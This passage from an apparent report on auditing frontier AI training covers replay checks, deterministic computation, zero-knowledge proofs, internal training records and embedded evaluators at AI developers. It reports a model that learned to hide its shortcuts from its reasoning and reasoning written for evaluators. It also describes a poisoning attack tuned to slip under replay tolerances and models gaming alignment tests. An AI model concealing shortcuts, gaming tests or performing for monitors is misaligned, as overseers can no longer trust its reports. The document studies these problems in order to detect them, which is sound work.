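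*OVIG* also caught every simple form of cheating in the tests, including skipping a tenth of each batch and secretly using lower precision. In a harder test, the cheat knew the limits and stayed just within them while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of 100 targeted answers in a 4-billion-parameter language model. Under *OVIG*'s limits it changed none, even with segments of 2,000 steps. Under Jia and colleagues' limit on the overall distance between weights, it changed 13 percent of the answers with 100-step segments and all of them with 2,000-step segments.

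These results may not carry over to the example run. The attack tests on the language model changed only about 25 million of its parameters. In one test, *OVIG* detected a change to a single input token, but a step of the example run has 40 million tokens, and the effect of one token could easily be smaller than the rounding differences. A cheat can also build up a larger change by using the full tolerance in the same direction in each of the run's 10,000 segments, whereas honest rounding differences tend to cancel out.

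The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of replays. If an honestly reported segment fails with probability f, an honest developer fails at least one of 300 replays with probability 1 − (1 − f)^300.

| False alarms per segment | Chance of at least one in 300 replays |
|---|---|
| 0.017% | 5% |
| 0.055% | 15% |
| 0.433% | 73% |
| 1.1% | 96% |

At most of these rates, a single failure does not prove cheating. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failed test attempts, an auditor would need about 17,500 honest replays without a false alarm to demonstrate the first row's rate directly. With 100-step segments, that is 1.75 million steps, more than the whole example run. The auditor therefore has to rely on a safety margin that nobody has tested at this size. A failed segment should be treated as a reason to investigate, first by replaying it on different hardware.

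### Making replay exact

If honest replays match bit for bit, the auditor needs no tolerance and can compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this in 2024 by calculating in higher precision than the model needs and rounding after each operation, which removes most differences between chips. But if one chip computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

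The method gave exact matches on three types of Nvidia chip, both for a small image classifier and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Its main weakness is the size of the logs. GPT-2 produced about 18 megabytes of logs per step of 512 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the example run's 40 trillion tokens would produce 1.4 exabytes of logs, over 20 times the size of a complete archive of its checkpoints. A larger model would need more per token.

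*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the logs by fixing the order of addition. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. The paper's software library, RepOps, calculates many of these sums in parallel but always adds the terms within each sum in the same order, on any supported chip. RepOps slowed the training of a 1-billion-parameter model by 67 percent on an Nvidia A100. It covered only 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip, so it would need much more work before it could replay a frontier run.

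Exact agreement also reduces the computation needed to settle disputes. If the auditor and the developer both re-run a segment and get different results, *Verde*'s protocol compares their hashes to find the first step where they differ, then the first operation within that step. A neutral referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

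Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The first version caused a slowdown of about 61.5 percent, which developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended the approach to reinforcement learning. However, *Detent* points out that these kernels fix the order only after other software has chosen which kernel to use, and that this choice may depend on the batch.

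The Chinese frontier developer DeepSeek has since reported, in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it uses kernels that are deterministic and batch-invariant from pretraining through serving. In ordinary software, many parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each part its own subtotal and then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. It also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication with its own. DeepSeek calls the slowdown "minimal" but gives no figure. It made these changes partly to make faults easier to trace, so other developers may have reason to adopt deterministic training even if nobody audits them.

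For *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s with deterministic settings. These settings slowed training by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with sequences of 8,192. The same slowdowns would add roughly $3 million to $14 million to the cost of the example run.

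| Method | Tested on | Slowdown | Exact match across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2 and an image classifier | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | Three types of Nvidia chip |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Training a 1-billion-parameter model | 67% on an A100 | Different types of chip |
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model | 61.5%, later about 34% | Different batch sizes |
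| Deterministic settings (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Training a 7-billion-parameter model | 1.6–8.2% | Repeated runs on the same hardware |
| DeepSeek's own kernels | DeepSeek-V4 | "Minimal" | Different batch sizes and repeated runs |

The lower-overhead methods in the table make a run repeatable only on the same type of chip. The auditor therefore needs matching hardware, which may be hard to find a few years later.

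Cesarano and Monperrus object that training is inherently non-reproducible. A single source of variation, even a changed driver, is enough to change the final hash, so a mismatch proves nothing. This fairly describes most existing runs, but DeepSeek's report suggests that it needn't be true of future ones, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem". Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that auditors use hashes for the deterministic parts of the process, such as data preparation, and other evidence for the rest. Replay suits this approach because one unpredictable component prevents an exact match only in the segments that use it, and the auditor can apply a tolerance to those.

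The objection still applies to large clusters. Frontier runs typically split single layers across the chips in one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the standard software for adding up the chips' partial results was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and that the deterministic alternatives lost 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. They propose a custom routine but have not built it.

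Faulty chips also cause mismatches, and no choice of kernel can prevent them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the example run's 83 million chip-hours would produce 830 to 8,300 errors, with about 25 to 250 of them in the 300 replayed segments. An exact comparison could therefore fail many honestly reported segments unless the developer caught and corrected the errors during the run, as Google did with Gemini. A dishonest developer could also pass off a manipulation as a chip fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

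### Proving the computation instead of repeating it

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could cover training as well as a model's replies, while keeping the data, architecture and weights secret. The auditor would not need a secure cluster or a copy of any checkpoint. But training is harder to prove than the replies that FlashProve handles, because it also involves calculating gradients and updating the weights. One earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times, which would make the example run cost $85 trillion. Earlier systems also had to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

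The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for the pretraining of dense models, reduces the cost by checking only samples of the calculation. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it commits to six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network separately records hashes of the messages between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place. The protocol then has three kinds of proof:

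- **The opening proof** covers one training step from the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it ran the declared procedure on them. This ties the description to a real computation but gives no information about later steps.
- **Step proofs** cover steps that the auditor picks during or after the run. The developer recalculates the chosen step and proves that randomly selected numbers follow from the committed ones under the chip's own rounding rules. Checking 4,605 numbers in an array is almost certain to reveal a change that affects 1 percent of them. If the change affects only one number in 100,000, the chance falls to about 5 percent.
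- **Stated invariants** are limits that the developer declares at the start, such as a maximum amount of computing. Each step proof includes the running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit. If the example run's developer had declared a limit of 10^26 FLOP, it could not produce a valid proof for any step after the 833,333rd.

Stated invariants could also cover claims about the data and procedure, such as the share of text that a public classifier flags or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. They would hold only for the declared run.

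Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $3.4 million to $17 million for the example run. Most of this pays for making training deterministic, so that the developer can reproduce the committed numbers exactly when challenged. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a suggested mix of challenges to a 405-billion-parameter model. Proving all of the model's layers for one step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. But that estimate is for a batch of 2,048 tokens, which would cost about a cent to replay. A step of the example run has nearly 20,000 times as many tokens, so the developer could afford to prove only a small part of each chosen step.

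Only parts of this design exist. The researchers measured the cost of determinism on a 7-billion-parameter model, but most of the other figures are estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The researchers call this their riskiest milestone, and their first target is a model with 1 million parameters, one 500,000th the size of the example model. The network device also needs development, and it would miss traffic between chips inside the same machine. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026, which looks optimistic because 13 problems are still open.

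### Choosing a method for the example run

If the example run is already finished and its developer used ordinary software, the auditor has to accept a re-run that matches the record within a tolerance, because the software added numbers in whatever order was fastest and didn't log that order. The auditor should match the original chips, software and division of work as closely as possible to reduce the differences. Calibrating the tolerance is expensive if the developer saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, because the auditor has to measure how much honest runs differ over segments of that length. Replaying five such segments on three hardware setups would cost about $2.5 million. Even then, the auditor should expect to detect missing data or skipped steps, but not a few planted documents.

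For a future run, the developer should use deterministic kernels from the start, archive the exact software, and keep enough of the same chips for the replay. Spending up to $14 million on this is worthwhile if the auditor needs to detect changes to the sampled segments that could be small enough to fall within a tolerance. The developer and auditor should also agree in advance on how to treat chip faults, and calibrate a tolerance for any parts of the run that can't be made exact. Reinforcement learning will probably need a tolerance even in a prepared run, because the auditor can't always regenerate an agent's answers exactly.

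## Reading training records inside the company

Some of what a developer does in training leaves no reliable trace in the model's weights. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

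An outsider could have discovered part of this without Google's records. A tester who only read the model's reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and probably taken that for an improvement. A more careful tester would have compared the reasoning with what the model did, since an edited test file is a shortcut whether or not the model mentions it. Given checkpoints from before and after the change, that tester would have needed about 40 shortcuts from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large. The comparison would have shown that the model had become less open, but not why, since new training data or a deliberate penalty from Google could have had the same effect.

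Replay would not have exposed the mistake either. The penalty was part of Google's original run, so a faithful re-run would include it and match the recorded checkpoint. Experiments on small models could show that such a penalty teaches concealment, but not that Google had applied one. To find the cause, an auditor has to look at what the training software rewarded.

### What the auditor reads

The auditor who reads training records is usually an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works at the developer with access to its internal systems. Six kinds of record matter most.

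| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning environments and graders | What earned or lost points | The version on file may not be the one that ran |
| Fine-tuning data | Which answers the developer treated as good | Another model may have written them |
| Training transcripts | What the model did and wrote, and its score | The written reasoning may omit what matters |
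| Compute logs | Which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long | A job's name may not describe its purpose |
| Decision log | Why engineers stopped, restarted or changed the run | Engineers may not record every decision |
| Staff interviews | What nobody wrote down | Staff may forget, or protect their employer |

An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools the model may use and the grader. Suppose the example run's developer says that it never penalised the model's reasoning. The auditor can read the grader's code, but the code may be long and may call on another model. A more direct test is to take a recorded answer a with its reasoning c, write a second version c′ that leaves out any mention of a shortcut, and run the grader on both. If the developer's claim is true, then

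score(a, c) = score(a, c′).

A grader that relies on a model may give a slightly different score each time, so the auditor would repeat each comparison.

Choosing the right transcripts matters more than testing a large number. Suppose post-training used 500 environments of equal size, and the penalty applied to only one. An auditor who drew transcripts at random would need about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one from the faulty environment, and that transcript might contain no shortcut to penalise. If the auditor instead chose, from each environment, one transcript that mentions a shortcut, 500 tests would cover every environment. The auditor also needs every version of each grader, because engineers change settings during a run and may have since corrected the fault.

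Nobody can read all the transcripts. If each of the 20,000 post-training steps used 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens, there would be 20 million transcripts, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take a person 5 million hours. The auditor therefore has to use a model to search them, then read a selection to check the search. The reasoning in the transcripts is also not always candid. Apollo Research, which tested Gemini 4 Argon before its release, found that the model sometimes wrote its reasoning for an audience. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". An auditor should give more weight to the actions in a transcript than to the reasoning beside them.

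Compute logs help an auditor determine where the training data came from, which replay does not settle. If the developer used another model of the same size to generate a trillion tokens for the example run, that took about 10^24 FLOP, or at least 700,000 chip-hours. The job should appear in the log of the system that assigns work to chips. The auditor could easily overlook it because it used less than 1 percent as much compute as the training run, and would have to ask what the smaller jobs were for.

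The decision log records abandoned attempts, which a series of checkpoints cannot reveal. Suppose a model that still cheats has a 20 percent chance of passing the developer's test for cheating. If the developer tries four remedies and none of them works, the chance that at least one of the four resulting models passes is

1 − 0.8^4 = 59 percent.

An auditor who sees only the passing result will think much better of it than one who knows about the other attempts.

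### Searching data without releasing them

In a data inspection, the auditor examines the training data directly or has someone search it. Reading a random sample works well for finding common material but can easily miss rare material. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents from the example run and finds no dangerous biology, the 3/n rule puts the share below 0.1 percent. Up to 40 million of the run's 40 billion documents could still be dangerous. Searching every document is therefore much more useful than reading a few thousand, provided the auditor knows what to search for.

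The developer can do this without handing over the data. It runs the auditor's search program and returns the counts, with a few matching passages for the auditor to read on the premises. This is enough if the auditor suspects only honest error, but an auditor who suspects deception should run the program personally, on a machine in the developer's building that releases only the results.

Sometimes the auditor also has secrets, such as a list of the most dangerous biology papers. The list could help people who want to cause harm, and a developer that knew it could remove only those papers. Both sides can instead convert their texts into hashes and compare those. Changing one character changes the hash of a whole document, so it is better to hash every run of, say, 13 consecutive words. A copy with a new title or a missing page will then still share thousands of hashes with the original.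 A summary or translation will share almost none, so this method finds copies but not other texts with the same content. Anyone who has the papers can compute the same hashes and work out which papers are on the list, so the two sides would need to mix in a secret key that neither holds alone.

The auditor should also test the search. If the auditor already has access to some segments of the run through replay, they can draw 300 documents from those segments and search for each one. If the search finds them all, it probably covers at least 99 percent of the data in those segments. A purchased collection that was never added to the search index would show up as a cluster of missed documents.

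### Checking that the records are complete

An auditor can test whether the decision log is accurate by picking entries and confirming that the events happened. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor has to start from events and look for the matching entries, as financial auditors do when they start from delivery notes and look for the invoices. In a training run, the auditor can start from restarts in the chip scheduler, alerts from monitoring systems, gaps in the step numbers and messages between engineers. If the scheduler shows that a run went back to an earlier checkpoint eleven times and the log has explanations for nine of these, the auditor can ask about the other two.

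Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what is missing from both. Suppose the decision log contains 40 changes to post-training, and interviews with staff who haven't consulted the log bring up 20, of which 15 are in it. The log then seems to contain about three-quarters of all changes, so the estimated total is

40 × 20 / 15 ≈ 53,

with about 13 missing from the log. With so few interviews the plausible range runs from 45 to 75. The estimate also assumes that staff are no more likely to remember the changes that someone recorded. In practice people probably remember and record the same dramatic events, so the true total is likely to be higher.

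Evidence from outside the company, such as electricity bills, is harder to falsify. With servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s might draw 70 megawatts, or about 118 gigawatt-hours over ten weeks. A second run of that size would be obvious from the bill. A week of fine-tuning on 1,000 chips could change the model's behaviour a great deal, but it would use about 0.2 gigawatt-hours, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

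An embedded evaluator can also check the logs for their own activity. If they ran 60 jobs on the developer's systems, all 60 should appear in the logs they receive. This catches faulty logging but not a developer that deletes other people's entries. To detect such deletions, the auditor has to receive a commitment to each day's logs from the developer during the run. Even then, the auditor won't learn about a decision made in conversation and never written down unless someone mentions it.

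### Reviewing the developer's own argument

In a process review, the auditor examines how the developer reached a conclusion rather than repeating the measurements behind it. METR has done several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see the material that would be withheld from the public.

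A review in May 2026 shows the kind of fault this work can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

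A process reviewer may be able to judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence but not whether that evidence was chosen fairly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

### METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data directly to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, rather than to study a single training run. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data covered pretraining,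 reinforcement learning, the computing used in each, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

METR's central judgement, published on November 5, was that on clearly specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's central analysis, Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

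Access to the private records changed what METR could say. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the document implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but gave readers little indication of how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early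 warning threshold.

The public can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what kinds of information are missing but have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence.

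Redaction was not standard in METR's earlier work with companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject. Anthropic described the November redactions as aimed at information that could accelerate other developers, which includes details of how a company speeds up its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, according to Brinsa.

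Canceling a check gets less notice than redaction but may matter more to an auditor of training runs. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. The evaluator still knows a finding that is redacted from the public, but when a developer cancels a check, nobody outside the company learns the answer. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason for the decision, though there may have been a good one. The episode still shows why an agreement should fix the list of checks in advance.

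In October, while this work was under way, Anthropic widened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

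### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
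|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Not specified in the quoted terms |
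| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | One report; OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

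METR's assignment is closest to what the Google example requires. An evaluator with transcripts and checkpoints from a single large run could compare what the model did with what it wrote, and trace any change to the training steps where it began. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo has the broadest assignment, and its access to records of training interventions would help it determine whether engineers had removed a problem or only its symptoms.

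Transluce published unusually full terms for its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because those may be the most capable models OpenAI has. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

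Critics compared the pilots with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

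The missing messages make it harder to test whether the records are complete, because engineers' conversations are one of the few sources that nobody wrote with an auditor in mind. The interview rules also make this harder. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Interviews under these terms are mostly useful for helping the evaluator decide which record to ask for next.

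Apollo's December complaint, which OpenAI disputes, is about the scope of its access rather than secrecy. The published terms don't settle the dispute, because they cover "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" data without specifying who selects the checkpoints or what counts as relevant. But Apollo's first question, whether training gave models an incentive for subversion, concerns all of the training. If Apollo sees only part of it, it can honestly clear only that part, however good its access.

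Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. The December complaint suggests that this right has some practical value, because readers learned about the disagreement over scope while the pilot was still running and OpenAI could widen the scope.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

SE Gyges titled an essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and Evelyn Aswad wrote about the independence of outside evaluators in Just Security in October. The terms of these arrangements give several reasons to doubt that independence. The developer chooses the evaluator, can decline requests for data and decides what the public may read. People also move between developers and evaluators. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer.

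Part of METR's answer is that it took no payment from Anthropic, only free access to its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It disclosed the job offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so free access is unlikely to sway it. Anthropic similarly says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that the alternative is to give evaluators deep access.

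METR's record partly supports its side. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and said in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say either. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions throughout.

An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR can do this work only if companies let it in, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. That admission counts in favour of METR's honesty, but it also supports the critics' best point. The pressure would exist even if everyone involved behaved well, and readers can't tell from the published findings whether it has softened them. Goodfire's case is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and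 that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because the project's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The remedy would be to show the full evidence to someone the developer did not choose. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly does this, because the unredacted report goes to a board committee that is separate from management but still part of OpenAI's governing structure. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A public body could also appoint a second evaluator to read the same material and state only whether the first evaluator's conclusions follow from it.

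Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely, which is a legitimate concern for developers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in the first, and probed METR's public infrastructure in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A second evaluator who worked only on the developer's premises and equipment, as Transluce will, would add less to that risk than one who took copies away.

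## Choosing checks for each claim within a budget

An auditor's budget seldom covers all five kinds of check, and no claim needs all of them. In the table below, "can confirm" means that a pass makes the claim unlikely to be false. "Can refute only" means that a failure is strong evidence against the claim, but a pass is weak evidence for it. The entries in the replay column hold if the developer committed to its record before the auditor drew any segments, and those in the last column hold if the auditor has tested the records for completeness.

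| Claim | Proxy runs | Finished-model access | Checkpoints | Replay | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Can refute only: a large misstatement shifts the loss | Weak evidence: token probabilities reveal the model's width | Weak evidence: the files show the model's size but not its token count | Can confirm, for the declared run | Can confirm: job logs also cover other runs |
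| Data | Nothing: the result is the same if the developer never ran the filter | Weak evidence: some texts are easy to predict anyway | Can refute only: loss on declared data should dip just after training on them | Can confirm that declared data went in; can refute only that other data stayed out | Can confirm: a search can cover every document |
| Procedure | Nothing: it tests the method, not its use | Weak evidence: different procedures can produce the same behaviour | Weak evidence: they date a change but don't explain it | Can confirm that the committed code ran | Can confirm: graders and logs show what earned points |
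| Lineage | Nothing: the small models are unrelated to these weights | Can confirm descent from the run, if the developer committed to the data order | Can refute only: a file from an unrelated run stands out | Can confirm: an unbroken chain from random weights | Can refute only: logs may show another model writing the data |
| Behaviour | Weak evidence: forecasts work for some tests | Can confirm that the model can do something; can refute only that it can't | Weak evidence: the final model may differ | Nothing: it reproduces weights without testing them | Can refute only: transcripts may contain what the developer denies |
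| Identity | Nothing | Can refute only, by comparing answers; a cryptographic proof could confirm | Nothing: a saved file doesn't show what the servers run | Nothing: it ends at the last checkpoint | Weak evidence: deployment logs can be wrong |

Replay and internal records provide most of the confirmation, but they also require the most cooperation. No check in the behaviour row can confirm that a model can't or won't do something. A larger budget only lowers the upper bound on how often the behaviour could occur.

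An auditor should usually start with the cheapest check that could refute a claim. For the example run's compute claim, that could be a $100,000 ladder of small runs. If the reported loss is far from the ladder's forecast, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to investigate before spending millions. A close match would not confirm the claim.

### Rewriting a claim so that it can fail

No check can refute a claim that is compatible with every possible result. "We filtered dangerous biology data" comes close to this. If the auditor finds a thousand dangerous papers in the example run's data, the developer can answer that it only meant the web pages, or that every filter misses something. The sentence would be true if the developer had removed a single document. A better version would be:

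> Before training, we ran version 3 of our biology filter on every document in the pretraining and post-training data, including purchased collections, and removed every document that scored above 0.5. The filter catches at least 95 percent of documents of the kinds listed in the annex.

The auditor could find either sentence false. A single document scoring above 0.5 in the training data would refute the first, and the auditor can look for one by rerunning the filter. To test the second, the auditor collects 500 documents of the listed kinds that the developer hasn't seen. A filter that catches 95 percent would miss about 25 of them and very rarely more than 35, so the auditor would reject the claim after 50 misses. A claim about what the model knows about biology is a claim about behaviour, and the developer should state it separately, with a test and a score.

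"We did not train on the model's reasoning" has a different fault. Taken literally, it is false of almost any model that reasons in writing, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the reasoning that led to it. Developers usually mean that the score didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. Even then, the sentence leaves out fine-tuning examples that engineers chose because the reasoning read well. A version that can fail would be:

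> In all 20,000 steps of post-training, no grader received the model's reasoning as input, except in the two environments listed below. Nobody selected, edited or rejected fine-tuning examples because of what their reasoning contained.

To test the first sentence, the auditor can remove the mention of a shortcut from recorded reasoning and run the grader again. If the score changes in any environment not listed as an exception, the claim is false. This test would have caught Google's accidental penalty. The second sentence is harder to check because it depends on selection scripts and what staff remember. Listing exceptions lets an honest developer that penalises its model for switching languages mid-thought make a claim that is both true and specific.

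A developer may well prefer the vague version of a claim because nobody can prove it false. The auditor can propose a more specific version and, if the developer refuses it, report the refusal.

### Whether companies claim enough to audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing puts the cart before the horse. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

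1. An auditor can verify or disprove only claims that are precise enough.
2. Companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for this, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.
3. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game it.
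4. What the world needs most is therefore new evidence, which outsiders can help to produce by investigating open questions as scientists do and publishing as much as possible of what they find.

Rewriting claims would help with the second premise but not the third. A developer can't make "our model does not scheme" precise until someone knows what to measure.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) eight months before Cotra's piece, but judging from the paper, they would probably say she defines auditing too narrowly. On their definition, auditors verify a company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, so a company cannot escape scrutiny by claiming very little. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews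 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* already proposes one such standard, under which outsiders would assess whether a company is following its published safety framework.

This reply works where a standard exists. There is no best practice for detecting a scheming model, so the auditor's criteria would depend on the auditor's judgement, which Cotra wants readers to be able to check. The two sides also differ over secrecy. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Cotra replies, in effect, that competing companies learn from one another's safety work mainly through published evidence, and that without it nobody can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that redactions and limited staff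 make complete openness impossible.

Cotra seems right to me about loss of control. Her argument is much weaker for most of the claims in the table, and she doesn't apply it to them. For instance, whether the example run used 40 trillion tokens is already a precise question.

The four claims that Apollo Research wants developers to be able to make fall somewhere in between. They are that training gave no incentive for subversion, that strong tests suggest no propensity for it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning. A single transcript could refute the claim about internal use. The claim about tests depends on what counts as a strong test, so Cotra's third premise is relevant again.

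METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is closer to Cotra's model because it starts from questions instead of company claims. METR proposes to study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It would also ask whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth.

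### What an investigation costs

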